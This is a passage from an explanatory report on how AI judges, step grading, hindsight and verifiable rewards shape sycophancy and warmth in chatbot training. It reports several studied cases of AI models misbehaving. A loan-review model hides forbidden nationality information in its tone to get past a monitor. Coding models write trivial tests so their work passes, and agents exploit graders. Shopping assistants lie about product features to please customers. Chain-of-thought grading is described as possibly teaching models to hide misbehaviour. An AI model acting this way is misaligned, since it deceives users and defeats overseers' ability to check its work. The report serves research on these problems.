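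A developer can avoid some of this inheritance by choosing a judge that was not trained on preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge was usually a model trained only to predict text, and the grader in the OpenAI study was trained on examples of helpful answers instead of comparisons. Neither choice guarantees neutrality, because ordinary text and examples of good answers also reflect people's attitudes toward praise and politeness.

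An AI judge's instructions can also bias it. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges that accept or reject answers to questions about videos, with a few worked examples in the prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted about 82% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than people did. An equal imbalance toward rejections had no such effect. Like a rater's good mood, this leniency mostly cancels out when the judge compares answers. It matters more with yes-or-no criteria, because a lenient judge may credit an answer with a point it never made.

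Developers can also correct how much each attribute counts. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to a set of reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With the same six attributes, the new weights did better than a rubric for three of the four judges tested and about equally well for the fourth. A rubric leaves the judge to decide how important each criterion is, but a developer could set the weight for empathy directly. Fitting the weights to labels from raters who favor warmth would reintroduce the bias.

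### Matching the spread of human opinion

An AI judge can report how divided people are instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a person would prefer the second of two answers. They used the reward

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the person in the training data chose the second answer and 0 otherwise. If 60% of people choose it, a judge that always reports 100% earns an average of 0.60, while one that reports 60% earns 0.76, the highest average possible. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true share, even if each training pair has only one label.

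With this method, the average squared error fell from 0.126 to 0.076 for one small model and from 0.182 to 0.089 for another. These errors are still large, typically 28 and 30 percentage points, though part of that is because the test estimated the true share from only ten votes per pair. The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the answers were swapped, one judge gave the same verdict 90% of the time, up from 50%. A much simpler correction, which rescales the judge's scores by a single number, achieved a large part of the gain in accuracy but did not make the verdicts more consistent.

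The votes in this experiment came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, rather than from people. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs labeled by three human experts, one of the trained judges matched the experts' majority choice 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test measured agreement only with the majority, so we can't yet tell from this work how closely the method can match the spread of human opinion.

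Even perfect calibration would only keep the bias from growing. A calibrated judge gives the warm answer 53% because 53% of people chose it, including those the compliment swayed. To lower that figure, the developer has to change the question or the people whose opinions the judge learns to predict.

### Can AI critiques help human raters?

A developer can also keep human raters and have an AI model criticize the answers before the raters choose. The rater reads both answers and the critiques, checks the points that seem important, and makes the final decision. Saunders and colleagues studied this use in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which Bai and colleagues cite as close in method to their own critique step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two more recent studies, both from 2024, that gave AI critiques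 directly to reward models. It also lists McAleese and colleagues (2024) among the researchers who have trained specialized models as judges.

The critiques themselves can be wrong. Bai and colleagues found that those from their 2022 model were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. Current models are much more capable, but a rater still has to check what they write. Suppose a critic reads 100 answers that are about as error-prone as the assertive ones in Hosking's experiment. It flags 20 of the 25 that contain a factual error, along with 15 of the 75 that don't. A rater who believes every flag will penalize 20 faulty answers and 15 sound ones. A rater who checks each flag carefully will penalize only the 20 faulty ones, but the work will take longer. (The critic's numbers are invented.)

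Critiques, like fact-checking, probably reduce misplaced confidence more than they reduce the enjoyment of praise. A critique can point out that the business plan's cash-flow figures don't support "What a brilliant plan," but it has nothing to refute in a compliment on the woman's courage.

Developers could ask raters to choose both before and after reading the critiques, to measure how often the critiques change their minds. On practice items with known answers, developers could also check whether the new choices are correct more often. This check is especially important if the critic is trained on raters' approval, because it could then learn to write persuasive criticism of correct answers.

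### What companies have disclosed

Companies produced much of this research, but it doesn't show which standards they apply to their own products. OpenAI released code and example data for its rule-based rewards, but the policy in the paper is a simplified example that, according to Mu and colleagues, doesn't reflect any real content policy. In 2025, Scale AI released the rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues used to train a small public model. Li and colleagues, several of them at Google, and Cao and colleagues, several of them at Meta, tested AI judges in experiments but didn't describe how either company grades its chatbot's answers.

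OpenAI also hasn't published how it weights the rewards it combines in training. Without the criteria and weights, outsiders can't tell whether a company's rubric includes something like "is supportive," or how many points it is worth.

### Cheap labels and shared mistakes

AI feedback makes the standard much easier to change. If human raters have misunderstood an instruction, the developer may have to discard their labels and collect new ones, and may not discover the problem until after training. With an AI judge, a corrected instruction applies to every answer from then on. AI feedback can also make better use of a small amount of human work. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers for their rule-based method. When they cut the human safety data to the same number of answers, the resulting model did slightly worse than the rule-based one at both avoiding unsafe content and answering safe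 requests.

But an AI judge that applies one standard consistently will also repeat its mistakes. If the errors in its labels on similar pairs have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 of those labels contain about as much information as 10 independent ones, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for raters who judge alike. A million labels would contain no more. Human raters can share errors too, but a developer can recruit people with different backgrounds more easily than it can find AI models that learned from different text.

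The danger is greatest when the judge shares a mistake with the policy. Suppose both models contain the false assumption that $500 of advertising will bring in 400 customers. The policy approves the woman's marketing budget, the judge marks the assessment as correct, and training makes such answers more common. Because the two models agree, the assessment appears to have been confirmed. Checking it against real advertising costs would reveal the mistake, and a rater who has run a small business might notice it. A developer can save human effort by using an AI judge for routine criteria, but still needs to check a random sample of its decisions using people or outside facts. The sample should include decisions on which the AI models all agree.

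### Who writes the principles?

Written standards give the few people who write them a lot of influence over the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, the judge saw one of 16 principles chosen at random for each comparison, so the principle that mentions a "polite and friendly person" guided roughly 11,400 of the 182,831 AI labels. Suppose that principle always led the judge to pick the warmer of two equally harmless answers, while the other 15 split evenly. The warmer answer would win 1/16 + (15/16 × 0.5), or 53% of comparisons, so one sentence by one author would produce the same bias as the crowd of raters in the business plan example.

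Anyone can find the word "friendly" in a list of 16 principles and object to it, but nobody can work out what standard more than 100,000 preference labels add up to by reading them. Bai and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing some set of principles, even if these remain hidden. They acknowledge that they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and recommend that a larger group of stakeholders rewrite such principles and adapt them to the place where people will use the model. A company that did this for a model that gives business advice would have to ask the people who receive the advice, since some want encouragement and others would rather hear about the cash problem in the first line.

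## Does it help to judge the reasoning steps or the later result instead of the finished answer?

A rater who compares two finished answers gives one verdict on everything in them, from the arithmetic to the greeting. To get a narrower judgment, developers can ask raters to mark each reasoning step separately, or to wait until they know what happened to someone who followed the advice. Grading steps has made AI models better at mathematics, and ratings that take the result into account have improved shopping advice in simulations. Neither method has been tested much on personal advice, where flattery is harder to tell apart from help.

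### Grading each step of a solution

Process-based feedback covers the steps a model took to reach its answer, while outcome-based feedback covers only the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Every answer is a whole number, so a computer can check it.

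For the outcome-based version, the researchers had a language model write many solutions and trained it on the ones that ended in the right number. For the process-based version, they trained it to imitate full solutions written by people. Each model then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. To train one of the reward models, people read solutions and marked the first step with a major mistake. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer still contained a faulty step:

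| Model learned from | Method of selection | Wrong final answer | Faulty step, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Full solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Full solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

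Training on final answers alone and training on full solutions led to similar numbers of wrong answers, although a person has to write only one to four tokens for a final answer and hundreds for a full solution. But the model trained only on final answers more often reached the right number by bad reasoning. In one solution, it calculated that a man uses six face masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day," and arrived at the correct total for two days.

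The figures for faulty steps are rough because the people checking them often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average, and the share would be 7.9% if both checkers had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

The reward model trained on final answers also learned to check the steps. Its scores agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to make the final answer wrong.

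### Do step labels also improve the final answer?

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that judging the reasoning steps helps. The team, at OpenAI, tested models based on GPT-4 on a set of difficult math problems called MATH. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A reward model trained on these labels selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the 500 test problems, clearly more than a reward model trained on final answers did. On more than 200 questions from exams too recent for the models to have seen, the step-trained reward model selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained one.

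The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. To save money, they used their large reward model in place of human labelers. Reward models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why the earlier study found no such advantage. In their smaller experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. With more labels, the step-trained reward models did better. A label that marks a whole solution as wrong doesn't show the reward model where the mistake is. Most attempts at hard problems contain a mistake, so each additional label of this kind teaches the model little.

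The scoring formula matters for flattery too. The score of a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct multiply to a score of 60%. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 13%. Because no factor can exceed 1, adding a sentence can never raise the score. A compliment in a reply about the business plan could at best leave the score unchanged, whereas a rater giving one overall verdict might let the compliment make up for a wrong figure. The protection would be weaker if the compliment made the rater more lenient toward the surrounding steps, as the halo effect suggests it might.

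The labelers in this study could see the correct final answer while they worked. The researchers also gave them mostly solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in the wrong number, so the labelers spent their time on persuasive mistakes. Advice has no answer key, so its raters would lack this help, and a developer could not select persuasive mistakes the same way.

Both studies are several years old, and newer work tries to use fewer step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used a fifth of Lightman's public dataset and added three outcome-labeled examples for each step-labeled one. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. A model writes a check of a solution and then predicts whether the solution is correct, and training rewards only the prediction. The idea is that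 checking the steps properly leads to better predictions, so the model's checking should improve as well.

Automatic step graders still have weaknesses. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), the strongest model tested, Gemini 3.1, judged whether steps were valid with 94.1% accuracy but found the first faulty step only 82.5% of the time. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step-trained reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Lightman's team only selected among finished solutions and did not train a model to score well. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a model trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the grader's flaws, as it can with any learned reward.

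### Rewarding a forecast of what a step will achieve

Steps can also be actions, such as the replies in a long conversation or the searches an AI agent runs before it answers. An early action can change how people judge later ones. For example, a chatbot might use its first reply to win a user's confidence and so get better ratings for its later replies.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval." Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the first action that leads to the largest total reward:

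r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA replaces everything after r₁ with an overseer's approval, a₁:

r₁ + a₁

The overseer bases approval on a forecast of how useful the action will be later, and must not base it on the action's actual results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

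Suppose a chatbot will give two replies. It can start by praising the business plan, which earns 0.5, or by asking what advertising costs in the woman's town, which earns 0.6. Both rewards include the overseer's approval. The second reply normally earns 0.6, but after praise the woman's better mood raises it to 0.9. With no discounting (γ = 1), starting with praise earns 1.4 in total and starting with the question earns 1.2, so ordinary training favors praise. MONA compares only the rewards for the first reply, so it favors the question. Decoupled approval addresses the same kind of spillover by asking for feedback on an answer the user did not receive.

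The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the most relevant setting, a language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time, so a model could gain by cheating.

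The model with ordinary training cheated without the monitor catching it, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and then using that difference in its second step to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model made about as many correct decisions as anyone could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. A system can evidently use tone to carry information that its overseers have forbidden it to use.

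In the second setting, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on separate, thorough ones. The MONA model earned less reward in training but wrote better programs. The researchers had told both models to start out as bad programmers, to leave room for improvement. The third setting was a small grid game in which an agent could block a camera and collect the same reward twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA.

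Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA cannot stop a model from choosing a single reply that agrees with the user instead of telling the truth. The overseer rates that reply directly, so the model still gains by pleasing the overseer. MONA also rules out good strategies that no overseer would foresee. The researchers do not recommend it for today's systems, but intend it for future ones whose plans people may be unable to follow.

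### Can a step of advice flatter the reader?

A step in a math problem is right or wrong whatever the reader thinks of it. A rater can also check some steps in advice, such as "Your budget assumes that $500 of advertising will bring in 400 customers." But the reply might continue, "You know this neighborhood better than any consultant, so your estimate is a sensible starting point." That sentence is both a step in the argument and a compliment, so a rater who grades steps could approve it because it is flattering, just as a rater of whole answers could.

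An agent can also flatter through its choice of actions. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes agents that build a user's faulty reasoning into their plans, or pass on only the search results that fit the user's view. Every result shown might be accurate, so a rater checking the steps one by one could approve them all without noticing what was left out. Uesato and colleagues had a related worry about rewarding outcomes outside mathematics, where manipulating people may raise the satisfaction they report.

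Step grading has since spread beyond mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports its use for reasoning about images and for agents that work over many turns, and *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols. One of the closest cases to advice is *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024), which scores each step of a medical note written by an AI model. In its example, a step containing an invented prescription for ibuprofen and a neck brace scored 0.0067. A separate completeness score is useful because it catches omissions, such as a missing MRI scan in the same example. But a medical note is a record, so a checker can compare it with what happened at the visit. None of these projects grades the steps of advice about someone's business or marriage.

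When a step has no clear right answer, researchers commonly score it in one of two ways. One is to estimate the value of an action from the eventual outcome, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes for agents, but this brings back the dependence on later events that MONA is meant to remove. The other is to ask an AI judge, which *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) calls a flexible option when progress is hard to specify. Even if an AI judge doesn't enjoy compliments, it can still prefer flattering text, as Bharadwaj's tests showed.

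A developer could test whether step grading helps with advice by giving raters answers that contain planted errors. Each answer would have a warm version and a plain version with the same error. Half of the raters would mark each sentence as true, false or impossible to check, and the other half would compare whole answers. If warmth made raters who compared whole answers miss the error more often than it did raters who marked sentences, step grading would have reduced the effect of warmth.

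Grading visible reasoning can also make misbehavior harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and developers check it for signs of misbehavior. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to leave out whatever a grader would mark down. OpenAI regards this as a risk, but Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* confirms that graders saw chains of thought during the training of some of the company's recent models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had done no damage.

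### Rating advice after seeing the result

Hindsight feedback comes from a rater who has seen the real or simulated consequences of an answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly on shopping advice. A customer is choosing among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see each product's features, so the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves.

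The researchers had an AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, play a customer, simulate the results of purchases and give two kinds of preference labels. For immediate feedback, the customer compared two conversations without knowing how the purchase would turn out. For hindsight feedback, the customer first learned whether the product met the requirement. The customer learned only about the product they had bought in partial hindsight, and about all the options in full hindsight. The researchers used these labels to train smaller models as shopping assistants, with 10,000 comparisons for each task.

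They measured real usefulness separately from satisfaction. A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. These are the results for one of the assistants, Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

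| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Real usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a separate reward model (PPO) | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a separate reward model (PPO) | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers of the first assistant were almost perfectly satisfied, but because no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of them must have bought something without the feature they needed. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one conversation, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. None did, and the assistant trained with hindsight said so. With full hindsight, satisfaction and usefulness rose together during training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with restaurant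 recommendations and online courses, immediate feedback again made the advice less useful, and hindsight improved it.

Two hundred people then tried out the assistants based on a different model, Llama 3 8B. Each received a shopping requirement, chose questions to ask, read prepared answers and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product:

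| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant, even though it was much more useful.

This is good evidence that people can be pleased with advice that will soon disappoint them, at least when they can't check the facts. It is weaker evidence about real shopping, because participants spent no money of their own, the researchers set their requirements, and there were only ten scenarios.

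People also didn't supply the training labels. To check the simulated customer, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios, and the AI model's preference matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still get ten out of ten about once in 20 tries.

Hindsight works well against false information, which was the assistants' main fault, but it would do less about tone. The warm and plain answers about the business plan give the same advice, so if the woman follows it either way, the results are the same. The rater then has only the answers left to compare, and the warm one could keep its 0.12 lead. Hindsight would make a difference if the tone changed what she did. If "What a brilliant plan" led her to sign the lease, the rater would see the empty restaurant kitchen a year later, and if the plain answer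 put her off before she reached the cash problem, the rater would see that too.

### How accurate does the simulation have to be?

Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation can help. Raters giving immediate feedback have to imagine how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence what they imagine. A simulator without access to the conversation may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make its predictions more optimistic. The researchers tested this by simulating the results with the small assistant model itself, which was less accurate than the 70B model. With PPO, usefulness fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

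The kind of error matters, though. Suppose the meal-delivery company will fail if the woman signs a lease now. One answer tells her to test demand first, and the other encourages her to sign. The simulator predicts the failure with probability q. Raters who see a failure choose the cautious answer 90% of the time, and raters who see a success choose it 20% of the time. The cautious answer then wins this share of comparisons:

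0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

In an invented example, if the simulator is right 80% of the time, the cautious answer wins 76% of comparisons. If the simulator is right only 30% of the time, because it is too optimistic about new companies, the cautious answer wins 41% and training pushes the model toward bad advice. The two answers break even when the simulator is right about 43% of the time. A simulator can therefore make many mistakes without reversing the outcome, unless most of them favor the same bad advice.

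Shopping is an easy case because the simulator only has to establish whether a product has a feature. To judge the business plan, it would have to forecast demand, rent and competition in a particular town. It would also have to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N periods changes the estimated difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ)

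where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one period, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 per month and R is 1, the possible error is about 2.5 after a year and 0.2 after three years. A simulation of the woman's first six months would look fine and end just before her cash ran out.

A chatbot can also affect the result by influencing the customer. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The purchase met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain. By the researchers' formula, its usefulness was 770/950, or 0.81. Full hindsight would have revealed the cheaper model, but in real life people rarely find out what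 would have happened had they chosen differently.

Farquhar and colleagues object more broadly. They repeated the loan experiment with approval based on a result. A frozen copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the outcome determined the reward. The model again learned to cheat, this time by conveying nationality through the sentiment of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to it. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and they say Liang's method gives up this protection.

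Liang's assistants deceived customers within a single conversation, which MONA does not help with. Farquhar's models cheated across several steps, and feedback based on results can make that worse. The first problem is more pressing today for a chatbot that gives short advice, but an agent that runs a company's advertising for months would have many more chances to learn to cheat across several steps.

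A developer can also wait for real behavior instead of simulating it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts several user behaviors at different times after a reply, whereas the model trained on "love" reactions at Meta predicted only one. The developer can then count some behaviors in a reply's favor and others against it, which makes it easier to notice when a policy is increasing one kind of reaction at the expense of the rest. Later behavior is still an imperfect measure of benefit. Participants in Cheng's experiment said they were more likely to return to the model that had endorsed them.

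### Checks that need no rater

For some tasks, a computer can check the result directly. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one, and a math problem may have a known answer. A developer can use the outcome of the check as the reward, often called a verifiable reward. Praising the user's question doesn't raise this reward, because it doesn't affect whether a program passes its tests.

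The reward is still only as reliable as the check it is based on. Farquhar and colleagues note that in their programming task, a model could look up the expected outputs and write a program that simply returns them. MONA doesn't prevent this because the shortcut happens within a single step. The reward in Wen's programming experiment had a similar weakness because it used only the two easiest tests.

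Automatic checks can also cover single steps. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the system breaks a task into operations with declared input and output types, and a program verifies that each step matches those types. The researchers contrast this with reward models trained on individual steps, which can be fooled because they only predict whether a step is correct.

Parts of the business plan would suit such a check. If the woman has $40,000 and loses $6,000 a month, she has $4,000 left after six months and runs out in the seventh. A program can confirm that an answer names the right month, but not that fifty households are enough to test demand, that she should delay the lease, or that criticism was fair or kind. Raters' feelings can most easily affect those judgments, so automatic checks remove that influence mainly where it was already easiest to detect.

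### Delay, cost and noise

The methods differ in what they demand of a developer and in what can still go wrong:

| Feedback | Delay | Main cost | Main source of noise | What can still distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | None | Many labels from skilled readers | Disagreement about faulty steps | A persuasive step or an omission |
| Simulated result | Short | Building and testing the simulator | Errors in the forecast | Advice that hides better options |
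| Real result | Weeks to years | Keeping in touch with users | Luck | Feelings about the result |
| Automatic check | None | Writing a thorough test | Very little | Gaps in the test |

Luck makes real results a weak signal of an answer's quality. Suppose that 70% of companies succeed after sound advice and 60% after poor advice. If we compare one company from each group, the one with sound advice does better 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4), the one with poor advice does better 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6), and they tie the rest of the time. If raters go by the results and split ties evenly, sound advice wins only 55% of comparisons. Collecting more cases helps here, because luck favors neither kind of answer.

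Missing results can introduce their own bias. Owners whose companies failed may be less likely to answer a survey a year later, so if flattering advice led to more failures, that advice would look better than it was. With a long delay, developers may also replace the model before the first results arrive.

Feelings can affect even a rating based on a real result. A woman whose company has just failed may give a low score to the adviser who told her to test demand on fifty households first, because the warning is now painful to remember. A developer could ask her what happened instead of how satisfied she is, with questions such as whether she ran the test, when she signed the lease, and what month the cash ran out. She might misremember some details, but she could answer without deciding whether she liked the advice.

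## When should a rater's feelings count toward the reward?

A developer can keep a rater's feelings out of the record by asking her for dates and figures instead of her opinion of the business advice she received. This makes sense if the goal is sound advice. But people also ask chatbots for comfort and encouragement, and those answers are partly meant to affect how they feel.

### Requests where feelings are part of the target

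Suppose a man writes that his father has died and that he can't bring himself to move his father's chair. He isn't asking a factual question. A reply that doesn't leave him feeling a little less alone has mostly failed, even if everything in it about bereavement is correct.

A learner's feelings matter mostly because of what they lead to. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who feels stupid after spending hours on a math problem that everyone called easy. She needs a correct solution and enough confidence to try the next problem. A developer can check whether she tries it. Telling her that a wrong solution is nearly right might cheer her up just as much, but it wouldn't help her solve the next problem.

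Feelings can also affect whether a person takes in bad news, such as the cash problem in the business plan. A developer could test this by asking the woman the next day when her money will run out. If people who read a gentler reply are more likely to remember that it runs out in the seventh month, the gentleness has made the advice more useful and should count toward the reward.

In each case, the feelings that matter are those of the person who asked. A paid rater who reads the message about the chair is probably not grieving, and may admire a sentence that the son would find hollow. The rater's reaction is at most a clue to how the son would feel.

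### Three reports about one reply

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot late at night because his cat has died of a blocked bladder. He noticed on Saturday that the cat was straining, but he waited until Monday to see a vet. He asks whether the cat would have lived if he had gone at once. Assume that treatment on Saturday would probably have saved it, and that the early signs are easy to mistake for constipation. The chatbot could reply in several ways:

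- **False comfort** tells him that nothing he could have done would have made a difference.
- **Blunt truth** tells him that treatment on Saturday would probably have worked.
- **Gentle truth** tells him the same, explains how easily owners mistake the signs, and advises him to call a vet the same day if another cat ever strains like this.
- **An essay** on losing animals is beautifully written and true throughout, but never gets to his question.

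A rater could report three different things about each reply. With invented ratings from 1 to 5, the reports might look like this:

| Reply | "This pleased me" | "This would help the person who asked" | "This is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False comfort | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Blunt truth | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Gentle truth | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Essay | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If the developer asks only "Which do you prefer?", the essay may well win. Asking which reply is more helpful is also ambiguous, because raters disagree about whether "helpful" means informative or supportive, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. If raters instead score help, truth and "This pleased me" separately, the gentle truth scores highest on help and ties for first on truth. The "This pleased me" score is still worth collecting, because the developer can check how closely the other two scores correlate with it, but it shouldn't count toward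 the reward here.

"This would help" is the hardest of the three to report, because the rater has to predict how a reply will affect a stranger. False comfort might help the man sleep tonight but lead him to wait again when his next cat falls ill. The developer may therefore need a vet to judge whether a reply was true, even though the man is the best judge of whether it comforted him.

Tone alone cannot separate false comfort from gentle truth, since both are reassuring. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues more generally that validation and rapport look the same in sycophantic answers as in appropriate ones. In the studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), sycophancy was consistently linked with perceived empathy. A developer who asks raters only how empathetic a reply is could therefore reward false comfort.

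### Training models to be warm

The best-known evidence that making models warmer has drawbacks comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer tone. They instructed it to reassure and encourage the user and validate their feelings while preserving every factual detail. The instructions appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then trained five models, from the small Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

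The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised them by 4.9 points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine, or 7.4 points on average after adjusting for model and task. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and test. Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary of the work, gives an example. Most models say the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it helps.

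The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. The gap between the warm models and the originals depended on what the user added:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

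Of the personal remarks, those expressing sadness widened the gap most, while anger and happiness made no significant difference to it. This is unfortunate, because a developer would most want a warm model for sad users.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap to 7.0 points. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

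No rater compared answers during this training, so the experiment shows what imitating warm text can do to a model but provides little direct evidence about preference labels. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that raters who reward warmth over correctness could be one source of the problem. Another possible source is human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. Ibrahim and colleagues tested neither explanation.

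### Does warmth have to cost accuracy?

Shi and colleagues dispute the conclusion. A cold rewrite is itself a change of tone, so they added a neutral control. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of conversations with the chatbot's original wording, and trained other copies on warm rewrites. These are the changes in accuracy on three of the sources of questions that Ibrahim's team had also used, in percentage points:

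| Model | Misconceptions: original wording / warm | Trivia: original wording / warm | Medicine: original wording / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −9 / −9 | −2 / −6 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3 | −9 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 / −2 | −14 / −5 | −10 / −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points across the nine pairs with the original wording and by 5.9 points with the warm wording. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

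The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Training on direct, concise answers may have improved Ibrahim's cold models enough to hide some general damage from retraining. Shi's team used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, and two of the three tests in the table were multiple choice. Ibrahim's team scored free-text answers and found hardly any loss on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth may cause most of its harm when a model writes freely to someone who is sad and mistaken, and the comparison in the table did not include such users.

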